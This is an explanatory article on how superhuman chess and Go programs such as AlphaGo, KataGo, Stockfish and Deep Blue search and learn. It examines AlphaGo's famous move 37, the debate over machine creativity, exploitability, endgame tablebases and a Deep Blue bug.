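# Inhuman strengths and inhuman blind spots in superhuman chess and Go programs

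## How do chess and Go programs choose their moves?

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no dice and no hidden information, and the best computer programs now play both far better than any human. The turning point in chess came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go, it came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

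These programs differ from strong human players in more than making fewer mistakes. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee looked like an error to expert observers, who later came to admire it. Amateurs have beaten KataGo, a free Go program of superhuman strength, by setting up a capture that a beginner would see coming. Both events are hard to understand without knowing roughly how such a program chooses a move.

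### Go in brief

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. The empty points directly next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

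The aim of Go is to control more of the board than the opponent. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which remaining stones could not escape capture, remove them and count the score. Programs usually play under stricter rules that John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in *The game of Go*, which don't require this agreement. Each side scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its own stones surround.

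Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. The American Go Association (1991) sets komi at 7½, and the half point prevents ties. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places two to nine handicap stones before White's first move.

### Fast search with an evaluation function

Chess and Go have far too many possible lines of play for a program to follow every one to its end, which would let it play perfectly. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives the usual estimates of about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. The number of possible sequences therefore has about 124 digits in chess and 360 in Go. Every program limits its search in two ways. It stops following a line after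 some number of moves and estimates who is ahead, and it spends little or no time on most of the legal moves.

Deep Blue and the older versions of Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers develop, relied on speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of features that people had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Such a sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so the program first played out any pending captures and checks.

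The search used a method called alpha-beta. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead against the best reply. If it then finds a reply to move B that wins its queen, it can drop B without examining the other replies, because that one already makes B worse than A. This cut never changes the result of the search. Stockfish also made cuts that relied on assumptions, such as that passing would be worse than moving, which is nearly always true in chess. It examined about 70 million positions per second.

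In 2024 the Stockfish team removed the handcrafted features from its evaluation function, which now relies entirely on neural networks small enough to run at high speed. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses a single network. Its developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions that they had scored with a network from Leela Chess Zero, a rival program with a larger network and a slower search. The two designs are now less distinct, though their searches still differ.

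### Search guided by a policy network and a value network

Alpha-beta search never worked well in Go. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces, but a Go stone may be worth a great deal or nothing depending on stones on the far side of the board. Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go by hand. The best Go programs before AlphaGo estimated a position by playing many fast, half-random games from it to the end and averaging the results. They reached the level of strong amateurs.

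AlphaGo learned the two estimates it needed. Its policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability of being worth playing. This probability is called the move's prior because the program computes it before searching from that position. The value network estimates who will win from a given position.

Silver, Huang and colleagues trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time in games it had not seen. They then improved a copy by letting it play against earlier versions of itself, and the improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. They trained the value network to predict the winner from 30 million new positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. An earlier attempt to train it on whole human games had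 failed because the network memorized how those games ended and did badly on new ones.

During play, the 2015 version of AlphaGo took its priors from the original network, which imitated humans, so each prior was in effect a forecast of what a strong human would play. The improved copy was the stronger player, but the original worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved copy had narrowed to a single favorite.

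### One move, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search uses the two networks together. It starts from the current position and builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time.

Each step begins at the top of the tree and walks down, choosing at every position the move with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule in this form:

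score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average of all the value estimates that the search has collected so far beneath this move.
- P is the move's prior from the policy network.
- N is the number of times the search has tried any move from this position.
- n is the number of times it has tried this particular move.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight the second part gets; Wu used 1.1.

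Q is higher for moves that have turned out well in the search so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has not yet tried much. This bonus shrinks as n grows. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, using the same networks. It therefore searches as if the opponent evaluated positions the same way it does.

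The walk eventually reaches a position that is not in the tree. The program adds the position and runs the networks on it once to get priors for its moves and a value for the position. It then goes back up the path, adding one to each n and updating each Q with the new value. This completes one visit. (The first AlphaGo also played a quick game to the end from each new position and mixed the result with the network's estimate. Its successors dropped this step.) After hundreds or thousands of visits, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

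Some invented numbers show how the rule behaves. Take Q as a probability of winning, set c to 1, and suppose the search has made 100 visits among three moves:

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.085 | 0.605 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.55 | 0.100 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.050 | 0.500 |

The next visit goes to B, which has a slightly higher average than A and fewer visits. Suppose C is really the best move, but the value network misjudged it on its only visit. If the averages for A and B stay the same, the search will not return to C until it has made about 600 visits. If C's prior were one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would not return until about 4 million visits.

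So a low prior does not rule out a move, and given unlimited time Q outweighs P. In a real game, though, a move with a low prior may never be searched deeply if its first few visits give poor evaluations.

A program that searches selectively can beat one that examines far more positions. The chess version of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program of this kind, examined about 80 thousand positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, yet it beat Stockfish in a match reported by Silver and colleagues. Search also makes a program much stronger than its network alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move with the highest prior.

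### Learning from self-play

Unlike the 2016 program, AlphaGo Zero learned from no human games. It began with a single network, set randomly, that gave both priors and values, and it improved by training on games against itself, called self-play.

The program trains by playing games against itself, using the search to choose every move. After each game, training moves the network's priors toward the share of visits that the search gave each move, and its value estimates toward the result of the game. The search usually picks better moves than the priors alone would, so the network learns from a somewhat stronger player than itself. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

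AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to surpass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version 100–0.

AlphaZero applied the same training method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, again starting from random play with only the rules. It lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish. Although the method was the same, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

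KataGo, the program that appears most often in later research, follows AlphaZero with changes that let it train with much less computation. Wu reports that its main run took the equivalent of about 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero for Go. Some of the reduction came from giving the network facts about Go as extra inputs and from training it to predict the final score and the owner of each point, as well as the winner. The final ownership of each point helps show where on the board a game went wrong, which the result alone does not.

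Like the search, self-play can miss good moves that seem unlikely, because a program that never tries a move never learns that it is good. During training, AlphaZero and KataGo add random noise to the priors at the top of the tree so that the search sometimes tries moves it would have skipped. Wu found that noise was not always enough. A good move could look bad on its first visit and never get a second, as happened to move C above, so he had KataGo give such moves a minimum number of visits during training. These methods help the program find good moves in positions it reaches, but they help less with whole kinds of position that two copies of the same program would never steer toward.

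### What "superhuman" measures

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human chess player, at 2804 in December 2026. The hobbyist list *scct unofficial 5* (2026) rated the program Stockfish 18 at 3803 in February. The gap of about 1,000 points only loosely indicates the difference in strength, because the hobbyist list is based on games among programs and has no fixed link to human ratings. Measured progress among programs also depends on the test. The Stockfish team reported a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18, but the hobbyist list puts the two versions 3 points apart, which is within the margin of error. In the team's own tests, version 19 has since gained up to 44 more points.

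In Go, the clearest sign of the programs' strength is the handicap given to human players. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in July 2026, he received two stones and extra time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

All of these figures describe average-case strength, which is how well a program does against ordinary opponents who are trying to play well. Worst-case robustness is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beat it. A program can be very strong on average and still have poor worst-case robustness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will win most rounds against people who favor scissors, but will lose every round to anyone who plays paper. A rating based only on games against the first group would accurately measure the player's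 results against them without revealing this weakness.

Game theorists measure a program's worst-case performance by its exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define this as the amount by which the best possible opponent's average result exceeds the result when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and colors are assigned at random, two perfect Go players would average 0.5 each. If some opponent can win 90% of its games against a program, the program's exploitability is at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5.

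The figure is given as "at least" because there may be a better opponent that nobody has found. Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate the best strategy against a program, so researchers can only search for opponents that beat it and report how well they do.

Self-play does not guarantee that a program will be free of exploitable weaknesses, even though each version trains against an opponent that plays to win. Certain idealized forms of self-play provably converge on play that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs may not. They remove the weaknesses that appear in the program's games against itself, and a weakness that both sides share may never appear.

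"Superhuman" therefore normally refers only to average-case strength, which is what matches and ratings measure. No test can directly measure a program's worst-case strength.

High exploitability also does not necessarily mean that a program has a strange defect. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol lost 100 games out of 100 to AlphaGo Zero, which puts its exploitability at or near the maximum, but it lost because AlphaGo Zero was a better player. Wang and colleagues therefore require more than a high win rate before they call something an attack. The opponent must beat the program and yet lose to players whom the program would beat easily. General skill cannot explain such an opponent's wins, so they must come from a specific weakness in the program.

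## What was move 37, and how did AlphaGo find it?

Move 37 came in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul, on March 10, 2016. AlphaGo had won the first game the day before. This time it played Black, so it moved first and made the odd-numbered moves.

### The game and the reactions

AlphaGo broke with professional habit before move 37. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, wrote on the day of the game that professionals would have extended along the bottom edge at move 13, while AlphaGo played at the top. Move 15 was a peep, a stone that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart. Players usually save the peep for much later, and Kierulf wrote that they never play it without extending at the bottom first.

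At move 36 Lee placed a stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to stake out territory on that side. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the commentator Michael Redmond, an American professional of the top rank, thought P7 would be the "more normal move" for Black. P7 would have supported Black's stones in the lower right. AlphaGo instead played P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line farther from the edge.

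Players call this kind of move a shoulder hit. It presses an enemy stone toward the edge. The defender extends along the side and collects a strip of territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the center. Whether that is a good trade depends on the line, counted from the edge. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) quotes the traditional saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third brings territory and the second only defeat. A normal shoulder hit is on the fourth line, against a stone on the third, and each stone the defender adds encloses two points beneath it. AlphaGo's stone was on the fifth line and Lee's on the fourth, so each stone Lee added would enclose three. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that the move seemed to professionals to give territory away.

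Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, because he assumed that someone had relayed the move wrongly. A viewer describes the scene in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One poster in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* had heard that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at the move, though that report is second-hand. Lee left his chair with his clock running, and he spent about 15 minutes on his reply, according to Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*

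Opinion changed quickly. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 five months earlier, called the move "a moment of inspiration" in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. He also said it went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto after the match that the move might challenge long-held beliefs about Go, and cited Redmond's view that a revolution in understanding the game could follow.

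The stone proved useful later in the game. Go Magic says it linked distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups at once and prepared later attacks. Kierulf says it made sense of the early peep, and counts about 10 points of territory that Black eventually held there.

Lee resigned after nearly five hours. He told reporters that he was "speechless" and had never felt ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's 2016 report *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from about the midpoint, when the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

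### What "one in ten thousand" means

In a post on Google's blog after the match, DeepMind wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human", a figure usually repeated in accounts of the move. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, which turned that game in his favor. Fan Hui adds that the number came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The part of AlphaGo that could produce such a number was the policy network trained on human games to predict what a strong human would play.

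The figure is therefore a prediction of human behavior, not a measure of how good the move was or of AlphaGo's chance of winning. AlphaGo was doing well, whereas a program with one chance in ten thousand of winning would be hopelessly lost.

After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board were still empty, so someone choosing among them at random would pick P10 about once in 325 tries. The network's forecast for the move was roughly one-thirtieth of that, because it had learned from human games that people avoid such moves.

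The number is less reliable as an exact probability. The network was trained on games from an online server, so its predictions reflected how players there moved, and most of them were weaker than Lee. The figure is also hard to check, because testing whether humans choose such a move once in ten thousand times would take tens of thousands of comparable positions. Move 78 has the same round figure, which suggests an order-of-magnitude estimate more than a measurement. Even an exact probability of one in ten thousand would not establish Fan Hui's stronger claim that no experienced player would ever have made the move.

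### How a search can reach such a move

If the version of AlphaGo that played Lee still took its priors from the network trained to imitate human players, its search started with a prior of about 0.0001 for P10. How could the search then choose a move with such a low prior?

The selection rule scores each move by adding its average value so far to a bonus that depends on its prior. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the match. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and an untried move starts at 0, meaning an even game. The constant c is 5, and the search has already visited the position 100,000 times.

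Suppose a conventional move has a prior of 0.5 and has received 90,000 of those visits, with an average value of 0.15. Its bonus has shrunk to about 0.009, so it scores 0.159. The shoulder hit has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits. Its bonus is

5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.158

The two moves are almost level. Within another thousand visits or so, the bonus for the shoulder hit will have grown enough for the search to try it. What happens next depends on the value that comes back:

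| Shoulder hit | Average value | Bonus | Score | Conventional move's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before its first visit | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| After a first visit with a good result | 0.20 | 0.079 | 0.279 | 0.159 |
| After a first visit with a poor result | 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 0.159 |

With the good result, the search returns to the move immediately. The bonus fades to almost nothing within a hundred visits, but as long as the move's average stays near 0.20, it beats the conventional move on value alone and gets nearly all the visits. With the poor result, the search doesn't return to the move until the total reaches about 180,000 visits.

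AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, so a move discovered late also had to catch up in visits. In this example, the shoulder hit would need about 90,000 more visits to overtake the conventional move. As a safeguard for such cases, AlphaGo kept searching if its most-visited move did not also have a high value (Halina, 2021, *Insightful artificial intelligence*).

So the search could consider an unlikely move, but AlphaGo would play it only if it had a high value. Bailey concludes that this value more likely came from the value network, which had learned from self-play, than from the quick games that AlphaGo mixed into its estimates. Those games followed a policy trained on human moves, so they were unlikely to favor this one.

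She also argues that the move was far from inevitable. Training involved a good deal of chance. Another run might never have explored positions of this kind, and then the value network would not have learned to rate them highly. She found nothing in AlphaGo's published design to guarantee that the search, even with the networks fixed, would try every legal move at least once.

A network trained without human games can find the move without such luck. KataGo's main developer reports in the LessWrong discussion that a recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25% before any search, which is 2,500 times the figure DeepMind reported. The developer compares the network's preference to intuition and adds that no amount of calculation would have shown whether the move was good. The stones that result from the exchange are easy to foresee, but it is hard to judge whether they will be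 worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves, and the position contains no sharp tactics that would settle the question.

Players could see the same continuations as AlphaGo, but they had learned to judge the result as bad, while the value network had learned to rate it as good. The usual explanation, that the computer found the move by looking further ahead than a person could, therefore needs revising.

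### How good was it?

Later programs confirm that the move was sound. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

Modern programs' evaluations do not support the idea that move 37 won the game. KataGo's developer says that these evaluations barely change over move 37 and the moves around it. Both players had other options that were about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine. Another participant in the discussion says that KataGo rates move 37 as very good but not the best move, and Lee's reply as the best available. This fits the AI Sensei analysis, in which the program would play another exchange first, so its move 37 would be different.

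Hassabis has said that the move played a "decisive role" in the win. If the programs are right, he is overstating it. Lee has said he was never ahead, and a poster in emeraldemon's thread reports that around move 150 the professional Myungwan Kim could find no mistakes by Lee, apart from perhaps one missed chance at the top of the board. Both accounts suggest that Lee lost gradually. KataGo's developer says programs typically beat people this way, through many small trades that each come out slightly in their favor.

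The experts' surprise was still real. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still singled out move 37 as the "single creative play" that demonstrated what AI could do. It may well have convinced more people of AI's abilities than any other move of the match, but a move can do that without gaining much on the board.

### Was it new, and was the rest of the game inhuman?

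The claim that no human would play like this also needs some qualification. In emeraldemon's thread, the Go author Robert Jasiek pointed to Takemiya, a top-ranked professional known for building large areas in the center. Takemiya had pressed opponents down from the sixth line, which let them take territory on the fourth. He had also answered corner stones on the 4-4 point by playing at 5-5, which is a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Jasiek thought Takemiya would approve of AlphaGo's move.

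A poster in another forum thread, *AlphaGo self-analysis by Fan Hui*, argues more broadly that many moves people credit to AI resemble the experiments of *Shin Fuseki* ("new opening"), a movement among Japanese professionals in the 1930s. One example is an AlphaGo move that the professional Chang Hao had learned to regard as suitable only for handicap games or emergencies. The move appeared more than 1,000 times in a database of professional games, and Hashimoto Utaro had introduced it in the 1930s.

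These precedents are only for the type of move. Nobody in either thread produced a human game with the same shoulder hit in a similar position, so move 37 may still have been original in that kind of position. But the moves professionals consider unthinkable depend partly on what was in fashion when they trained, and so do the moves to which a network trained on their games assigns a low probability.

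Most of AlphaGo's play in this period looked familiar. Baker and Fan write that it knew the standard corner sequences and usually followed them. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* quotes an assessment that AlphaGo "played like a human professional player" in game 1. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost to a newer version in 2017 and told reporters that the 2016 version had been "pretty close to human beings" (Fortune, 2017).

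AlphaGo played other strange moves besides move 37. In game 1, it left a threatened corner alone at move 80 and repaired a weakness elsewhere that did not look urgent. The professional O Meien, who was at the match, wrote that virtually no human would play this way. According to Fairbairn's summary in *O Meien on AlphaGo*, O checked AlphaGo's log and found that the program had been examining a particular attack on the right side for some time, and that the repair prepared for it. AlphaGo launched the attack at move 102. Unlike move 37, the repair was part of a specific plan.

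### The argument over creativity

Commentators called move 37 creative almost at once, and people have argued about the word ever since. Hassabis wrote that a move counts as creative only if it is effective as well as original, because anyone can play an original move by playing at random.

The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly defines a creative product as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and Halina adopts her definition. Move 37 was certainly surprising. It was valuable in that it was a good move, though others were about as good. Whether it was new depends on how closely one thinks an earlier move must match it to count as a precedent.

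Boden also distinguishes creativity that combines familiar ideas in new ways from creativity that produces new things within an established way of thinking. The most radical kind, which she calls transformational, changes the way of thinking itself. Halina argues that AlphaGo achieved this kind, which people had traditionally assumed was beyond computers, because the program changed how players conceive of Go. She quotes a related point Lee made in the documentary *AlphaGo*, where he said he was most surprised that moves people had considered creative turned out to be conventional.

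Halina's case rests on AlphaGo's play as a whole, including its tendency to leave standard corner sequences early. A single move that professionals soon learned to accept would be weak evidence. Boden defines a way of thinking by the social group that shares it, so the transformation took place among Go players. AlphaGo caused the transformation, but did not need to recognize the conventions it broke.

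Halina also asks whether AlphaGo solves problems the way a creative animal does. Psychologists who study insight in animals look for two abilities. One is trying out actions mentally before performing them. For example, some ravens can pull up food hanging from a string on their first try, holding each length with a foot before pulling up the next. Researchers have suggested that the birds work out the steps in advance. The other ability is understanding general properties of things, such as rigidity or weight, well enough to use them in a new situation.

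She thinks AlphaGo has something like the first ability, because it uses tree search to test moves before playing one, but lacks the second. Tibetan Go, for instance, gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corner points of the board. A human Go player can adjust to that rule after hearing it once, but AlphaGo could not, because everything it had learned applied to the standard game.

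Bailey finds the move less remarkable. She would have found it stranger if AlphaGo, after so much self-play in so large a game, had learned only moves that humans already played. She doesn't object to people calling it creative if they are content to reduce creativity to "sampling from probability distributions".

A participant in the LessWrong discussion doubts that the label "intuition" can settle anything. Before 2016, many people said that computers would not master Go for a long time because they lacked intuition. After AlphaGo won, they concluded that it must have intuition. The participant objects that nobody had defined the word beforehand, so people adjusted its meaning to fit the result.

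Bailey and Halina largely agree that AlphaGo found the move through a search guided by learned estimates, but they differ over whether creativity is a property of the result or of the process that produced it. If it is a property of the result, a mechanical explanation doesn't make move 37 less creative, just as explaining what happened in Lee's brain wouldn't make his best moves less creative. But if creativity depends on the process, move 37 is no more creative than AlphaGo's most ordinary moves, because the program chose them all in the same way.

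KataGo's developer sees the difference between AlphaGo's play and human play as one of degree. Top professionals also intuitively find moves that strong amateurs would never consider, and often cannot explain them in words. On this view, AlphaGo judged such positions better than a professional would, just as a professional judges them better than an amateur.

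## What other play looked inhuman, and what produced it?

Move 37 looked wrong to professionals because AlphaGo's value network valued a familiar kind of trade differently than they did. Other moves by strong programs have looked just as odd for different reasons. Sometimes the program's goal differs slightly from a human player's, or the program never learned the conventions people play by. In simple chess endings, it may play perfectly. One of the most discussed computer moves in chess history was probably caused by a software fault.

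### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty, so its search looked for the move most likely to win, whatever the margin.

Suppose a program is ahead late in a game and has two candidate moves. The safe one wins 99% of the time, by half a point, and the ambitious one wins 95% of the time, by 20 points. For simplicity, assume every loss is by 10 points.

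| | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 95% |
| Average margin | 0.4 points | 18.5 points |
| Value if only winning counts (win = 1, loss = −1) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Value with a KataGo-style score term | 0.86 | 1.01 |

A program like AlphaGo plays the safe move because the ambitious one loses five times as often. To a spectator counting territory, this looks like wasting nearly 20 points.

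KataGo would choose differently because Wu gave it a second, smaller reward for the score. He weighted this reward at 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and at 0.4 after that. The reward follows an S-shaped curve centered on the result the network expects when the search begins, so a few points more or less than expected change it considerably, but winning by 80 instead of 60 adds little. The last row of the table assumes an arctangent curve, a weight of 0.4 and an expected lead of 10 points. Under those assumptions, KataGo would prefer the ambitious move until its chance of winning fell below about 89%.

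In Wu's formula for KataGo, a win is worth 2 more than a loss, and the score term can never add or subtract more than 0.4. Newspapers sometimes exaggerate the score's importance. Yangcheng Evening News' *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese report on the Shin Jin-seo match, calls KataGo a ruthless perfectionist that wants the largest possible margin. Wu included the score term to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for giving handicaps. In a handicap game, White begins far behind, so a program that counts only wins may rate all its moves as nearly hopeless. The score term helps it choose among them.

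Caution explains only some of AlphaGo's slack moves. Michael Redmond, who reviewed many games that AlphaGo played against itself, often found the winning side giving up points needlessly in the endgame. It might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left and finish ahead by 0.5. Giving up those points didn't make the win any safer, because the game was already decided. When every sensible move wins with near certainty, nothing leads a program that ignores the margin to choose the move that wins by the most points.

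A poster in the Go forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* points out that human professionals who think they are ahead may also try to reduce uncertainty instead of maximizing their lead. Another poster warns that a later mistake may then lose more points than the remaining lead. People keep a few spare points in case they make mistakes. AlphaGo needed fewer spare points because its value network had learned from games between strong programs. Its estimates already allowed for the mistakes that such players make, which are few in a simple endgame.

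### Play without the usual conventions

Go players often begin by placing a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from each edge of a corner. An opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and live in the corner, but this gives the first player a wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to warn against invading early, because a wall can be most useful when the board is nearly empty.

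In early 2017 a new version of AlphaGo invaded the corner at the 3-3 point within the first few moves of some of its games. It also left out the usual final exchange, which gains the invader a little territory but repairs weaknesses in the opponent's wall. With those weaknesses left, the wall was worth less than players had assumed. Professionals soon copied the idea, and the early invasion became one of the most common openings in top-level Go. Baker and Fan wrote that spring that players of all levels were re-evaluating "centuries of inherited knowledge".

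This version of AlphaGo was first trained on human games, which included thousands of examples of the old convention, but it stopped following the convention after training through self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences and later replaced some of them with its own variations. Much of what people had worked out over the centuries was evidently sound.

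In chess, the idea that computers play without dogma is older than self-play. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, called the machine "entirely free of prejudice and doctrine" and thought that young players who trained with it were becoming almost as free. In his account, the machine judged a move only by whether it worked. That was true of how those programs searched, but their handcrafted evaluation functions still contained a good deal of doctrine. A program that values a pawn at one point gives it up only for a concrete gain within its search or for enough compensation in the other features its programmers thought to include.

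AlphaZero had no built-in piece values. It learned to estimate only the result of the game, so a lost pawn mattered only as much as it reduced the chance of a good result. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In many of its wins, it gave up a pawn or more without winning the material back for a long time. In return, it got open lines for its pieces or an enemy king with little room to move.

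Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster, and Natasha Regan studied these games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). One pattern they describe involves the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board. Beginners learn not to move it early because it does little for the center. AlphaZero would push it up the board until it was close to the enemy king. There it took away squares the king might need to escape, and it could still cause problems 30 moves later, when most of the pieces were gone.

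It is debatable whether this style is inhuman. Attacking players have sacrificed pawns for activity since the 19th century, and Kasparov wrote in 2018 that he was pleased to see AlphaZero play in a dynamic style like his own. AlphaZero's play surprised chess players partly because they were used to computers that grabbed material and defended it.

### Perfect play in simple endings

An endgame tablebase is a file that records the correct result of every possible chess position with a small number of pieces. A computer builds it backward from checkmate. It first lists every checkmate position, then marks each position from which a player can move into one of those as a win in one move. A position is a loss if every legal move leads to a win for the opponent. The computer repeats these steps, one move further from checkmate each time, until it can mark no new positions. The remaining positions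 are draws. Tablebases covered all endings with up to six pieces, including kings, by 2005, and with seven by 2012.

A program that uses a tablebase looks up each legal move and plays one that keeps the best result, often the one that leads to mate soonest. It does this without evaluating the position or looking ahead.

An early example of inhuman play came in the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win for the queen. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a table for this ending and used it to defend. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, bet that he could win within 50 moves from a position where perfect play needed 31, but he failed. Playing from the table, the computer often moved the rook far from its king, which the books said was a mistake. Browne studied the ending, tried again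 and captured the rook on his 50th move.

Larger tables contain wins that nobody could have found at the board. One seven-piece position is a forced mate in 549 moves. In 1991, a search by Lewis Stiller found a six-piece win, with rook and knight against two knights, that takes 243 moves to reach the deciding capture. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would handle such endings no better than someone who had learned the rules the day before.

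The moves are hard to explain because they make no visible progress for long stretches. Human players divide a long win into stages, such as driving the king to the edge and then winning a pawn. In these endings the pieces move around the board with no apparent plan, and the only measure of progress is the number of moves to mate, which the table stores without explanation and which falls by one each time.

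Many of the longest wins would not count in a tournament, because a player may claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Chess authorities once extended the limit for certain endings that computers had shown to need longer, but later dropped the exceptions. Even if the moves in these wins look pointless, they are correct when there is no such limit.

### A bug mistaken for foresight?

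Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue was in a lost position and made a rook move that hastened its defeat. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built the machine, explained the move in a radio interview, *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). He said Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a random move, which was very bad.

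According to a popular account, Kasparov drew the opposite conclusion. Boyd, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, writes that Kasparov spent the evening puzzling over the move with his own chess computer and decided that it reflected calculation too deep for him to follow. Boyd draws on a book by the statistician Nate Silver, who said more bluntly in a documentary that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good" (Friedel, 2014, *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*).

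The next day, Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov in game 2 and he resigned, but analysts soon found that he could have drawn by perpetual check. Campbell guesses that Kasparov missed the draw because he assumed the machine would never make a mistake that allowed one, but adds that only Kasparov could confirm this.

Kasparov denies it. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo, with Kasparov's permission, that Kasparov thought the idea ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him. The bug is well documented. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a thread on a computer chess forum, Hyatt at first dismissed the story as nonsense. He accepted that there had been a bug after another poster quoted the book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips. In Hsu's account, the machine selected one rook move but played another, and a colleague fixed the bug that night. The same bug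 had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training game.

Hyatt still regards the effect on Kasparov as speculation. He had never seen Kasparov say anything of the kind. Schaeffer and Plaat's match report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* gives his view some support. They describe Kasparov as exuberant after game 1 and satisfied that the machine had played just as he expected, and they don't mention the odd move. But Kasparov could have discussed something different with his team that night from what he showed the audience.

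One exchange in the forum thread makes it more plausible that Kasparov misread the move. Hyatt, who wrote chess programs and had proofread Hsu's manuscript, suggested before he accepted that there had been a bug that the rook move might have been the best Deep Blue could find, which would have meant it had searched incredibly deeply. Another poster noticed that Kasparov had supposedly made much the same mistake.

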